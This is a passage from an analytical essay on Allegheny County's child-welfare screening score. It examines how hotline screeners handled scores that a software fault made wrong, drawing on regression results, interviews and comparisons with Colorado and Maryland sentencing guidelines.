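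That conclusion rests on very few families. If the 2020 data contained about as many false flags as the 41 in the 2022 paper, chance could easily produce a nine-point gap. With 41 referrals and a true rate of 66 percent, the observed rate would fall between about 51 and 81 percent in 19 samples out of 20. Counting each child separately makes the sample look larger, but siblings on one referral usually share one decision.

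### The 2022 regression

A raw comparison of screen-in rates can mislead if wrong scores were more common for certain kinds of allegation or in certain months. Fogliato and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to all 23,626 referrals from both periods. It predicts the log-odds of an investigation, which is the logarithm of the chance that staff screen a referral in divided by the chance that they screen it out:

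log-odds = b₀ + b₁S + b₂M + D(b₃ + b₄S + b₅M) + D(b₆High + b₇Low + b₈False + b₉Missing) + month + screener + allegations

S is the assessed score, from 1 to 20. M is 1 if the referral should have been flagged and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if it came after the launch. The last four variables record whether the score on the screen was too high or too low, and whether the flag was false or missing. They are multiplied by D because nobody knows what errors the software would have made before the launch. The final terms allow for seasonal changes in calls, differences in how strict screeners are, and the seriousness of different types of allegation.

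The researchers then fitted the same equation to a different outcome, using only the 14,263 referrals that staff had investigated. This outcome is 1 if the county accepted the family for services or connected the referral to a closed case and reopened that case. This regression helps show whether the investigations associated with each kind of error were justified.

| Term | What it measures | Investigated | Services or reopened case |
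|---|---|---|---|
| S | One extra point of assessed score | 0.064* | 0.082* |
| M | Being due a flag | −0.216* | 0.054 |
| D | The period after the launch | −0.620* | −2.094* |
| D × S | Change after the launch in the effect of one point | −0.002 | 0.087* |
| D × M | Change after the launch for referrals due a flag | 1.170* | 0.326 |
| D × High | Shown score too high | 0.174* | 0.203 |
| D × Low | Shown score too low | 0.530* | 1.015* |
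| D × False | Flag shown wrongly | 0.721 | −1.445 |
| D × Missing | Flag due but missing | −0.220* | 0.125 |

An asterisk marks coefficients significant at the 1 percent level, the threshold the researchers chose. A positive coefficient means the outcome was more likely.

The first five rows repeat the finding that the tool changed decisions. After the launch, investigations became much more likely for referrals due a flag and less likely for the rest. The effect of each extra point on the score barely changed on average. But when Fogliato and colleagues refitted the model with more weight on particular scores, they found that this effect had grown among high-risk referrals.

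#### Scores that were too low

The coefficient of 0.530 compares two referrals with the same assessed score, one displayed correctly and the other displayed too low. If the first had a 50 percent chance of investigation, the second would have a 63 percent chance, other things being equal. Staff who trusted the displayed score would have investigated the second less often, so this is strong evidence that screeners did not follow low scores blindly.

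If staff had only corrected the error, they would have treated the two referrals alike and the coefficient would have been near zero. The positive value suggests that families with scores that were too low looked more worrying than even the assessed score indicated. The second regression supports this. Its coefficient of 1.015 would raise an investigated family's chance of receiving services or having its case reopened from one in three to 58 percent. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that staff avoided errors of omission by using other information.

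The negative coefficient for missing flags doesn't by itself contradict that conclusion, because in 86 percent of referrals with missing flags the shown score was also too low, so both coefficients apply. The two sum to 0.31, which means that staff investigated these families more often than correctly scored ones, even though the default to investigate had disappeared.

#### Scores that were too high

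Staff investigated slightly more often when the shown score was too high. The coefficient of 0.174 would raise a 50 percent chance of investigation to 54 percent. The inflated scores may have influenced staff, but the investigated families were no less likely than comparable ones to receive services or have a case reopened, so the extra investigations may have been justified. Fogliato and colleagues note that the effect was largest among referrals with low assessed scores, which might suggest some automation bias.

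#### False flags

The strongest hint of automation bias comes from the false flags, where the results are consistent with errors of commission. A false flag appears to have made staff more likely to investigate (coefficient 0.721), and these investigations appear to have led less often to services or a reopened case (coefficient −1.445 in the second regression).

Most false flags came with a score that was too high, so their combined effect is again the sum of the two coefficients. That effect would raise a referral's chance of investigation from 50 percent to 71 percent. For an investigated family, it would lower the chance of services or a reopened case from one in three to about 13 percent.

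Neither false-flag coefficient is significant at the researchers' 1 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from −0.021 to 1.464, so it just includes zero. The second very narrowly misses the 1 percent threshold and is significant at the more common 5 percent level, but it is based only on those of the 41 referrals that staff investigated.

The 2020 paper had presented the handling of false flags as a success, because staff investigated 57 percent of falsely flagged referrals, compared with 66 percent of all flagged ones. The 2022 paper instead compares falsely flagged referrals with similar ones that correctly had no flag, and staff apparently investigated the falsely flagged ones more often. The two results are compatible, since staff may have resisted false flags more than correct ones and still investigated some families because of them.

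#### Checks on the model

Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that their equation is not quite right because the relationship between the score and decisions isn't a straight line. They refitted it with a flexible curve and got similar results, including for false flags (0.865 for investigations and −1.283 for services or a reopened case). Two other standard types of regression gave coefficients with the same signs.

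To avoid the months when newborns' scores were wrong, they also compared May to July 2016 with December 2016 to February 2017. The coefficient for scores that were too low rose to 0.668, and its counterpart in the second regression was 0.979. The false-flag estimates kept their signs but became too imprecise to be useful, because few false flags fell within those three months.

The confidence intervals allow for similarities among decisions by the same screener, but the usual method for doing this can make intervals too narrow when there are few screeners, as there were at this hotline. This hardly weakens the result for scores that were too low, where the coefficient is more than nine times its standard error. It does matter for borderline results such as the false flags.

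The difference in how screeners responded to low scores and false flags is also consistent with how the software worked. Screeners could investigate a referral with a low score without overriding a default, but they needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged one. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that this requirement may have caused the errors of commission.

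## Whether screeners recognised the wrong scores

From the way staff handled scores that were too low, De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that people were "seemingly able to identify that the risk is being underestimated". Getting from there to the claim that screeners add knowledge the score lacks takes an argument in four steps:

1. Screeners treated referrals with wrong scores differently from referrals with right ones.
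2. They did so because they had better information than the score on the screen.
3. That information was not among the model's inputs.
4. Screeners and the model therefore complement each other.

It is well established that screeners treated scores that were too low differently from correct scores. The reason is much less certain, and the scoring fault is poor evidence about anything outside the model's inputs.

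### Different treatment of wrong scores

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found the same basic pattern in 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, a period that ends seven months after the earlier papers' data. Among referrals with the same displayed score, the investigation rate was 27 percentage points higher when that score was too low than when it was correct. The gap fell to 16 points when the researchers accounted for the month and the supervisor, and to 12 when they also accounted for the allegations, the ages and number of people involved, and whether the caller was legally required to report.

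More than half of the raw gap therefore reflects ordinary differences between referrals. The original model used no information about the allegations, so a screener who investigated a serious complaint could correct a low score without considering the score at all. The remaining 12-point difference is still large, and far too large to be due to chance.

Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff investigated referrals with scores that were too high about 4 percentage points less often than correctly scored ones, while Fogliato and colleagues found that staff investigated them slightly more often. The results are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Cheng and Chouldechova in effect compare referrals with the same displayed score, such as two that both show a 15 when one should show an 11. Fogliato and colleagues compare referrals with the same correct score, such as two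 that should both show an 11 when one shows a 15.

The family with the inflated score came out lower in the first comparison and higher in the second, as expected if staff gave some weight to the score and some to the family's file. Staff therefore seem to have relied partly on a wrong score, and Cheng and Chouldechova describe inflated scores as "sticky".

### A screener who never looks at the score

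Suppose two kinds of referral both show a score of 12. One kind has an assessed score of 12 and the other 18, which appears as 12 because failed queries recorded the mother's jail bookings and the children's earlier referrals as zeros. A screener who has covered the score on her screen talks to the caller, reads the family's records in Client View and recommends investigating the families that worry her.

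Suppose a screener never sees the scores, so she can't notice when one is wrong. Under-scored families have longer histories than the other families, so more of them worry her, and she investigates 65 of every 100, compared with 35 of every 100 of the others. A researcher who sorts her decisions by shown score will find that she investigated the under-scored families 30 percentage points more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues found about the same gap for shown scores between 11 and 15.

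The table compares her with three other invented screeners. The percentages are the shares of referrals they investigate.

| Screener | Shows 12, assessed at 12 | Shows 12, assessed at 18 | Shows 18, assessed at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the score blindly | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Notices wrong scores and sets them aside | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| Gives every score one-fifth of the weight and the file the rest | 35% | 59% | 65% |
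| Never looks at the score | 35% | 65% | 65% |

Only the screener who blindly follows the score has results that clearly differ from the others'. The screener who catches every error has exactly the same results as the one with paper on her screen, and in real data the screener who discounts the score would be hard to tell from either of them.

Noticing a wrong score is very different from discounting scores in general. A screener who notices an error compares a particular score with a particular family and concludes that they don't fit. A screener who discounts scores treats right and wrong ones alike, without judging whether a particular score is wrong. A screener who never relies on the score gains nothing when it is right. If the county improved its model, that screener's decisions would stay the same, while those of a screener who uses the score but notices errors would improve.

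Allegheny County's staff as a group took the tool into account, since their decisions changed after the launch. Their earlier decisions give a rough idea of how much of the pattern they could have produced without any score. In the regression by Fogliato and colleagues, each extra point of assessed score before the launch was associated with a 0.064 increase in the log-odds of an investigation. Over six points, that would raise a 30 percent chance of an investigation to about 39 percent.

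This nine-point difference is close to the 12 points that Cheng and Chouldechova found after their adjustments, but much smaller than the raw gap of about 30 points in the 2020 paper, so old habits alone can't explain the raw gap. Either staff paid more attention to family history after the launch, or the under-scored families were more worrying in other ways, and there is some evidence for both.

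Screeners did notice some problems, since most of those in the county's surveys said they occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate. But Cheng and Chouldechova report that screeners didn't know about the fault. Both can be true, because a screener may find one family's score of 4 implausible without suspecting that the software is broken.

### Which families the fault hit

A failed query can wrongly set a value, such as the number of jail bookings or earlier referrals, to zero only if the true value was something else. Families whose scores came out too low were therefore mostly those with a substantial record in the county's systems, and screeners are likely to worry about such families whatever the score.

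Comparing families with the same assessed score only partly solves this problem, because those families can still differ greatly. One family might have an assessed score of 16 because of a single teenager, while in another all four children score 15 or 16. If the second family has more records, the software can also lose more of them.

This matters for the best-known number in the 2022 paper, the coefficient of 0.53 for scores that were too low. Relying on those scores would push the coefficient below zero, and correcting them perfectly would leave it near zero. Unless staff overcorrected, a positive value has to come from differences between the families, which may hide some reliance on the score:

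0.53 = effect of seeing a lower number + effect of the family looking worse in other ways

The coefficient of 0.53 combines the effects of the lower number and the family's circumstances, and the data can't separate them. The lower number may have had no effect, in which case the family's circumstances account for all 0.53. The coefficient would be the same if the lower number reduced the log-odds by 0.50 and the family's circumstances added 1.03. In that case, if a correctly scored family had a 50 percent chance of investigation, the under-scored family would have had a 74 percent chance with the right number on the screen and a 63 percent chance with the wrong one. Eleven of every 100 such families would have missed an investigation because of the fault.

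That possibility is not far-fetched, given how often investigations of such families led to services or a reopened case.

Fogliato and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They say their regression can't establish automation bias, because families with wrong scores may differ from the rest, but it can provide evidence of its absence. If staff treat right and wrong scores differently, they must be using something other than the score. This reasoning rules out blind obedience but not partial reliance, which seems more likely in a trained worker with the family's records open in front of her. Their finding that staff "avoided errors of omission" is too strong if it means that the low scores did no harm.

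Researchers often isolate an effect by comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off, assuming they are otherwise nearly identical. Fogliato and colleagues decided against this because many of the model's inputs are counts or yes-or-no facts, which make the underlying risk estimates jump instead of rising smoothly. Families on either side of a threshold may therefore differ in important ways. Nobody can reproduce the fault either, so nobody has isolated the effect of a wrong score on a screener's decision.

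### More investigations without the flags

After the launch, the investigation rate for referrals that should have had a mandatory flag rose to 77 percent, although most of them displayed no flag. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the increase, and both could hold even if screeners did not realize the warnings were missing.

Staff may have relied on the slightly wrong scores they were shown, which were still fairly high. A screener who saw a 16 without a flag, instead of a 19 with one, could believe the 16 and still be concerned. This can't be the whole explanation, because the investigation rate held up even in the rare cases where the placement score was far too low.

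The other explanation is that the tool led staff to pay more attention to family history. Fogliato and colleagues cite Green and Chen (2021), who suggest that risk scores can change the criteria people use to make decisions. A screener influenced in this way would investigate more high-risk families even when the software failed to flag them.

Differences between individual screeners fit this explanation. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at seven screeners who had handled at least 500 referrals both before and after the launch. Three of them made decisions that followed the assessed score relatively closely even before the launch, when they could not see it, and the connection grew little or no stronger afterward. The researchers suggest that these three had already relied more on the records the tool uses than on what callers said. The other four screeners' decisions followed the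 score more closely after the launch. The tool may have moved these four toward the way their colleagues already worked, but seven people are too few to be confident about this.

The flag seems to have mattered less than one might expect. By itself, the regression's coefficient for a missing flag would lower a 77 percent chance of investigation to about 73 percent. Staff who had seen a high score or read a long file were apparently inclined to send the case for investigation even without the flag.

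### Whether experience helped

De-Arteaga and colleagues noted in 2020 that many of the screeners in their data had learned the job before the tool existed, and wondered whether people hired later would do as well. If people learn to recognise wrong scores by screening calls without a score, screeners who had done so should have coped better with the fault.

Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and at least 300 after it. The 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and had each handled at least 300. The other 49, mostly temporary staff, together handled about a quarter of the referrals. All three groups received referrals with similar scores, and similar shares of those scores were wrong.

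The table compares referrals whose scores were too low with those whose scores were correct, among referrals that showed no mandatory flag. The comparison adjusts for the shown score, the month, the supervisor and the details of the referral.

| Screeners | Extra chance of investigation when the score was too low |
|---|---|
| Senior | 13.8 points |
| Junior | 14.8 points |
| Temporary | 14.0 points |

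These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.91). Judging by the standard errors, seniors probably did not outperform juniors by more than about four points.

Experience did affect how often screeners investigated. At an average shown score of 13, senior screeners investigated about 6 percentage points more often than juniors who handled similar referrals. Juniors also followed the score more closely. Their investigation rate rose by 1.1 percentage points with each extra point in the shown score, compared with 0.8 for seniors.

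Juniors followed the score more closely but appeared no more misled when it was too low. Their extra reliance was so small that a score six points too low would lose a family only about two more points with a junior screener than with other screeners, and the study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

Among the 1,494 referrals that did show a flag, when a senior screener had handled the call, supervisors were about 5 points less likely to approve an investigation if the score was inflated than if it was correct. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior screeners may be better at presenting reasons to close a referral. But the differences in supervisors' responses to the three groups of screeners were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.24).

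The study has limits. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, and the data don't include what screeners heard on the phone, such as the caller's tone or background noise. The researchers make no claim about whether anyone's decisions were good.

Even so, the results count against long experience having given screeners a special ability to detect bad scores. They fit better with screeners doing simpler things that a newcomer can also do, such as reading the family's records or asking the caller more questions.

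### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Judges in Maryland's circuit courts faced a similar problem. The state has advisory sentencing guidelines, and court professionals fill in a worksheet to work out the recommended sentence for each case, sometimes incorrectly. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) examines what judges did when the recommendation didn't match the facts of the case.

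These mistakes in the sentencing recommendations appear to have been ordinary human errors, unrelated to what the judge wanted. The comparison is therefore closer to an experiment than the one in Allegheny County, where the fault was more likely to affect some families than others. The recommendations influenced sentences for drug and violent crimes, even though judges were free to ignore them. For violent crimes, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high.

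If judges had been good at spotting errors, they should have caught both kinds of error, since the same case facts would expose either. The judges' preferences are a more plausible explanation. A judge who already thinks the guidelines are too harsh will welcome a lower number and look for reasons to reject a higher one.

Allegheny County's staff showed the opposite pattern. They disregarded scores that were too low but were somewhat influenced by scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that low scores may be easier to recognize as wrong, or that staff may care more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily. The Maryland results make the second explanation more plausible. In both places, people may have accepted the errors that supported what they were already inclined to do.

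Some evidence from Maryland suggests that familiarity matters. The lopsided response did not occur for property and drug offenses, which are simpler and more common than violent ones. Court professionals who completed more worksheets also made fewer mistakes. This doesn't conflict with the finding that senior screeners compensated no better than junior ones, because making fewer mistakes is not the same as catching other people's.

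Maryland's parole boards also later offset much of the guidelines' remaining influence, so the net effect on time served appears to have been small. In Allegheny County, an investigator can correct an unnecessary screen-in by closing the case, but nobody corrects a wrong screen-out unless someone calls again.

### A second reading of the same records

Even if screeners did correct the scores by using better information, that information may have been data the model was supposed to use. The correct records were still in Client View, so a screener could have looked there and found, for example, a mother's two jail bookings that the software had missed.

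The claim that screeners complement the model requires them to have what researchers call private information, which is knowledge about a referral that is not among the model's inputs. A neighbor's account of last night's argument would count, but the two jail bookings would not, because the model was designed to use them.

The studies mainly compare staff decisions with the assessed score, which comes entirely from county records. When those decisions match the assessed score better than the shown one, this suggests at most that staff knew what was in the records. Information they had beyond the records would show up in decisions that differed from the assessed score and turned out to be right.

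The coefficient of 0.53 and the later outcomes do point in that direction, because something beyond the assessed score must lie behind them.

Screeners could have been using private information, such as how bad the caller said things were, since the regression controls for the type of allegation but not its details. They could also have been weighing the model's own inputs differently. For example, a screener who sees four children at high risk may worry more than the maximum score would suggest, without knowing anything the software doesn't. The scoring fault can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

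There is another reason to be careful about applying these findings to a tool that works properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish forecasts from tasks with an answer that a person could know now, such as diagnosing a fault in a machine. They note that people can be expected to see when software labels a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at judging which children are at risk. A person could know now whether a mother has two jail bookings, but whether a court will remove her child within two years is a forecast.

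The fault mostly created errors that a screener could check against a record. A repaired tool still makes many errors, but they are inaccurate forecasts from correct inputs, and a screener can't find them by checking records in Client View. A screener who is good at catching missing jail bookings may be no better than the model at predicting which children will be removed from their homes.

### The value of a second reading

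A defender of the screeners could reply that catching software faults is valuable whether or not it shows that screeners had private information. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair of this fault to February 1, 2019, thirty months after the launch and two months after the county introduced the second version of the tool. If that date is right, the fault outlasted the original model, although the county has reported no scoring error in the second version. Until the repair, families with low scores depended on screeners who were willing to disregard those scores.

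This is a good argument for keeping a person in the process. The county could have caught many of the errors with less effort by using an automatic alert, which it now says the design should have included. But an alert catches only the problems its designers thought of, while a screener who knows that a family has been through three investigations will question a score of 2 whatever caused it.

Screeners guarded against scores that were too low much better than against scores that were too high. This may be partly because a missing jail record is easy to find, while few people would guess that a score was too high because the software had lost a record of public benefits.

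A second reading also takes time, which screeners were already short of before the tool existed. The tool saves them little work if they must still read everything in case the software is wrong. But if they stop reading because the score is usually good enough, the safeguard against wrong scores is lost, even though nobody decided to remove it.

Showing screeners the inputs might help them recognise wrong scores. The first version of the tool displayed a score without explaining it, and Fogliato and colleagues think that staff might have discovered the fault if they had seen the values behind the score. A line reading "jail bookings: 0" would look wrong to a screener who had just read about two bookings. But the researchers also warn that screeners might have trusted the listed values without opening the original records, in which case the zeros would have misled them more than the score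 did.

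## What screeners know that the score leaves out

A fact counts as private information only if it is missing from the model's inputs and can't be worked out from them. Suppose the teacher in the hypothetical referral mentions that the children's grandmother moved in last week to help their mother. No county record shows this yet, so no version of the AFST could use it.

A private fact can still be useless for prediction. Let X stand for the model's inputs, Z for the private fact and Y for the event the score predicts, which since late 2018 has been a child's removal from home within two years. Knowing Z improves the prediction only if

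P(Y | X, Z) ≠ P(Y | X)

Children with identical inputs to the score must face different chances of removal depending on Z, the information the screener has that the score leaves out. The grandmother's arrival probably meets that condition, but the teacher's nervous tone may not, even if a screener gives it a lot of weight.

### Disagreement without private information

A screener can also disagree with a score without having any extra information, for instance by interpreting the same inputs better. The second version of the AFST adds up separate weights, so it can miss facts that matter mainly in combination. It counts teenage parents and a parent's months in jail separately, but a screener may think a father's jail stay matters more when the mother is seventeen.

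Some evidence suggests that a better reading of the tool's inputs would improve predictions very little. When Vaithianathan and colleagues built the second version, they also tried random forests and XGBoost, which can pick up combinations of inputs. Their AUCs were 0.763 and 0.758, against 0.760 for the simpler model the county adopted. If flexible methods trained on 32,000 records found almost nothing more in the inputs, a screener with less than an hour per referral probably won't either. Screeners also have general knowledge of how families live, which those methods lack. Still, if screeners predict removals better than the tool, private information is the more likely reason.

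Screeners can also disagree with the score because they have a different objective. A screener may want to know whether the children are safe tonight, while the score estimates risk over the next two years. The county intended this difference. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) explains that the researchers chose long-run risk to complement screeners' focus on the allegation. They took the idea from hospitals, where a high readmission score can prompt a doctor to look beyond the crisis that brought the patient in.

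Suppose a mother has relapsed into drug use, her children are staying with an aunt this week, and the score is 19. A screener might agree that a court will probably remove the children eventually, but still close the referral because they are safe for now. That override is not evidence that the screener knows something the score leaves out.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that hotline workers generally based their decisions on immediate safety. Some thought a long-run forecast was a useful addition but didn't know how to weigh it when a family was in no present danger. Others rejected screening on long-run risk altogether. One screener objected that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, because only the agency can remove a child.

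### Which facts from a call reach the model

The second version uses only 14 yes-or-no entries to describe the current allegation, each for a broad type such as truancy, neglect or caregiver substance abuse.

| Fact from the call | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is named on the referral | Yes, through their county records | Yes, through their county records |
| Type of allegation | No | Yes, in 14 broad categories |
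| Who called | Probably not | No |
| What the caller described | No | No |

The second version's 126 weighted variables include whether the call came in the morning, but not who made it. The variable called "Other Referral Source" is an allegation category and doesn't identify the caller. The first version probably left out the caller too, since Vaithianathan and colleagues don't mention dropping this information when they describe what changed. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) refers to the third version without listing its inputs.

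A category is a poor guide to how serious a complaint is. The entry for neglect is the same whether a child has missed a dental appointment or a toddler has spent a January night locked outside. The model also has no measure of how much contact a parent has with a child, though it records whether the child lives in the mother's household.

What screeners know that the score leaves out depends on the version of the tool. The 2017 version did not use the fact that a call was about truancy, but by 2019 this was an input. Screeners choose the allegation categories, so some of their judgment now enters the score. One worker told Kawakami and colleagues that they did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" when this might raise the score unfairly.

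### What researchers saw and heard

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing staff at the hotline office, roughly five years after the tool's launch. They interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. They also watched the screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two of the supervisors make 14 decisions.

Staff paid close attention to details that were in neither the county's records nor the allegation categories. They tried to work out why a family had the record it did, since several referrals might mean repeated harm or just two separated parents reporting each other. Staff also considered the caller's relationship to the family and possible reasons for calling.

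The researchers think this supports De-Arteaga and colleagues' suggestion that staff caught wrong scores by checking them against information the model lacked. But the visits took place well after the scoring fault, so they show that screeners habitually use such information, not that they used it to correct the faulty scores. Screeners also had access to the correct records during the fault and could have relied on those instead.

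Another 2022 paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, also draws on interviews. It examines how workers used scores when trying to address racial disparities. The same ten researchers wrote both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The best independent evidence comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers read incoming reports and decide which to assign for investigation. Allegheny County's screeners make their decision at the same stage. In a January 2026 article in *Sociological Science*, Wildeman and three co-authors analyzed transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20, which they were supposed to open only after discussing the report.

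Unlike the interviews, the transcripts record what people said while deciding. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about four and a half on the current allegations and three on the family's history. The Colorado score used 460 variables but, like Allegheny County's first version, nothing from the current report.

The Colorado teams disregarded middling scores because these didn't point to either decision. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant, and some Allegheny County staff had the same difficulty with scores from 10 to 14. The Colorado teams accepted a very high or low score without criticism when it matched their view.

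The researchers found only two reports where a score changed the team's decision, and the team had first decided to close both. In one, a score of 16 led the team to take another look at ambiguous evidence about a child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse, so the team alerted colleagues who were already reviewing another report about the child.

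Wildeman and his co-authors also found no significant association between the scores and decisions (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04). This is weaker evidence than the transcripts, because the test included so few reports that it could have missed a modest association, and because a team can agree with a score without being influenced by it.

People may also be unaware of a score's influence. One Allegheny County screener told researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched this screener switch from closing a referral to investigating it after seeing a high score, even though no default applied. Statements such as "I decide whatever I think" are therefore poor evidence of independence.

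### Three decisions that depended on details

One screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a family with a high score that seemed to come mainly from the father's records. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff found no other immediate safety concern and overrode the score.

Some of this information may already have been in the model. The second version counts the months a parent has spent in Allegheny County's jail over the past one and three years, which presumably raises the score. It doesn't record whether a parent is in jail today, so it doesn't distinguish a father who is in jail from one who came home last week. The father's lack of contact with the child was private information, known to the screener but not included in the model. The screener may also have been assessing a different risk, because the score covers two years and the father might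 be released in that time.

Another family had a low score, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff decided to investigate. This example is clearer because even if the screener had added the relative to the referral, the model could have used only that person's county records, not what the caller had seen.

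The third example comes from Douglas County, where a team closed a report of suspected physical and supervisory neglect despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the child wasn't malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually made it home from school that day. The score could not reflect any of this. But a neglected child can have soap and get home from school, and the caseworker may have been looking for reasons to keep a decision the team had already made.

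The team may well have been right anyway. In Douglas County, even a child with a score of 20 had only a 35 percent chance of being removed from home within two years.

None of the three accounts includes what later happened to the child. The two from Allegheny County are also stories that workers chose to tell, and people probably remember the overrides they are proud of. The accounts show that screeners have information the score lacks, but they don't show that using it leads to better results.

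### Guesses about what the score contains

Screeners can't tell which of the facts they know are missing from the score unless they know what the model uses. For example, they shouldn't add a father's criminal record to the risk if the score already reflects it, or discount a high score because of that record if it doesn't.

Most of Allegheny County's staff knew very little about the tool's inputs or their weights. The county had deliberately told them little because the tool's designers feared that staff would manipulate the data to get the scores they wanted. Screeners taught themselves by betting on what a score would be before running the tool, or by leaving out a family member and running it again to see how the number changed. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

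Staff thought that repeated referrals and younger children raised the score, and both generally do. Other beliefs were out of date. One supervisor, for example, thought that receiving public assistance still counted, but the second version had dropped public-benefit records. It does include whether Medicaid paid for a child's birth, so poverty still affects the score indirectly.

These guesses are hard to judge. For example, workers believed that naming more people on a referral raised the score. Kawakami and colleagues point out that the number of children has a negative weight. But the maximum rule tends to give larger families higher scores, so the workers may have been right about the score they saw.

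Screeners who guess wrong about what the score counts can make bad overrides. In one case the researchers observed, a screener set aside a parent's criminal history because the parent had had a clean record for the past decade. That is sensible when judging the family directly, but it would be a much weaker reason to discount the score, because the second version mostly counts jail time from the past three years. Caseworkers in Douglas County likewise expected parents' criminal records to produce high scores, although their tool didn't use those records.

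Several Allegheny County workers wanted to see which factors had contributed most to a score, and one wanted to remove particular facts and see the effect. Such a display would help screeners avoid correcting for a factor the model had not used. It would also make the inputs easier to manipulate, as the county feared.

### Pressure to agree

Screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues about monthly meetings at which the county's analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some felt they had gone over an unspoken one in certain months. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure staff assigned most high-risk referrals for investigation. Some admitted to following the tool against their own judgment.

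Staff also had to explain each override in writing, which added to the pressure. The designers meant this to prompt reflection, but staff found it tedious and rarely heard whether anyone had read what they wrote. When someone did reply, it was often to explain why the score was right. These explanations should be the hotline's best record of what screeners know that the score leaves out, but staff had little reason to write them carefully.

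In its 2024 summary, the county acknowledges that screeners felt pressured and that some were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, but it concludes that staff have used the tool prudently and kept their role in decisions. That conclusion fits poorly with the interviews, in which staff told researchers that they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to, partly because they had given up on being heard. The apparent fall in high-risk overrides after 2019 may therefore reflect resignation as well as trust in the newer model.

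Pressure also affects what we can learn from an override. If staff object only when they feel sure, their overrides may reflect more private information than their disagreements in general. But when supervisors follow a default unwillingly, the records don't show what they knew.

Staff also felt pressure in the other direction. One supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening the caseworkers who investigate. Another worker thought always following the tool would require at least 50 percent more of these caseworkers. An agency can reasonably worry about overloading its staff, but that worry isn't based on information about the child.

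### How extra information can mislead

Screeners often use a caller's motives to decide how much to believe. Allegheny County's staff described "retaliation reports", in which parents in a custody fight keep reporting each other until the score is high. The developers gave custody disputes as one reason for dropping the re-referral model. A bad motive makes a report less reliable, but the report may still be true, since a parent who wants to win custody may also be the person most likely to notice that a child is being hurt.

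Douglas County's teams trusted police officers and healthcare workers but repeatedly questioned statements from young children and from adults going through a divorce. Those rules may be sensible on average, but if they are too strict, they will disadvantage the same children every time, and an experienced team will make the mistake more consistently than a new one.

Judgments about culture are even harder to check. Some screeners concluded that referrals had resulted from cross-cultural misunderstandings. Such a judgment could spare a family an investigation over a harmless custom, or lead a screener to excuse treatment that would cause alarm in another home. The direction of such errors matters for racial disparities. One screener recognized the risk of misjudgment and gave the score more weight in cases such as a dirty house, where a screener can easily mistake disapproval for evidence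 of danger.

Screeners can also count the same fact twice. Allegheny County's screeners read the family's history before they see the score, which is largely based on that history. Suppose a child starts with a 10 percent chance of removal, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the family's past referrals triple those odds. The chance should rise to 25 percent. A screener who triples the odds after reading the file, then triples them again after seeing a high score based on the same referrals, will overestimate the chance at 50 percent.

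An early study of the tool by Chouldechova and colleagues, which the county summarizes, found that decisions followed screeners' own ratings of risk and safety more closely than they followed the score. This could be because screeners have information that the score lacks, but it could also be due to shared prejudice or counting the same information twice. Screeners may also be recommending what they have already decided.

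People can correct such habits if they learn how their decisions turn out, but screeners get little feedback, and it is uneven. One supervisor, who had sent high-risk referrals for investigation under pressure, sometimes heard complaints from the caseworkers who investigated them, and so learned of at least some needless investigations.

Usually the only sign that staff wrongly closed a referral is another call, which is hard to interpret. In the county's records from 2010 to 2014, 53 percent of screened-out children were the subject of another referral within two years, while 5 percent went into placement. A screener who sees a family's name again may be seeing the result of an earlier mistake or one more call in a custody fight. If the first decision was wrong, a screener who assumes the call is about custody may close the new referral too and never learn of the mistake.

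## Which outcomes can show that a screening decision was right

Whether an override was right depends on how much danger the children were in, and no county record measures that directly. Much abuse and neglect stays hidden. When officials find it, they mostly record what they did about it, such as opening a case. Researchers therefore judge screening decisions by recorded events that tend to accompany maltreatment.

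Deaths and near-deaths from abuse come closest to a direct measure, but they are too rare for judging hundreds of overrides. Vaithianathan and colleagues found 21 children in Allegheny County who died or nearly died more than 50 days after a referral between April 2010 and February 2015. Staff had screened out 10 of the 21, but the county recorded about 60,000 screen-outs in roughly the same years, so those 10 are little evidence about screeners' usual judgment. The cases aren't clear evidence for the score either, because half of the 18 referrals with enough data for a placement score scored below 15, well under the mandatory flag's cut-off of 18.

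### Who produces each stand-in

| Stand-in | Who produces it | When | How the screening decision can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
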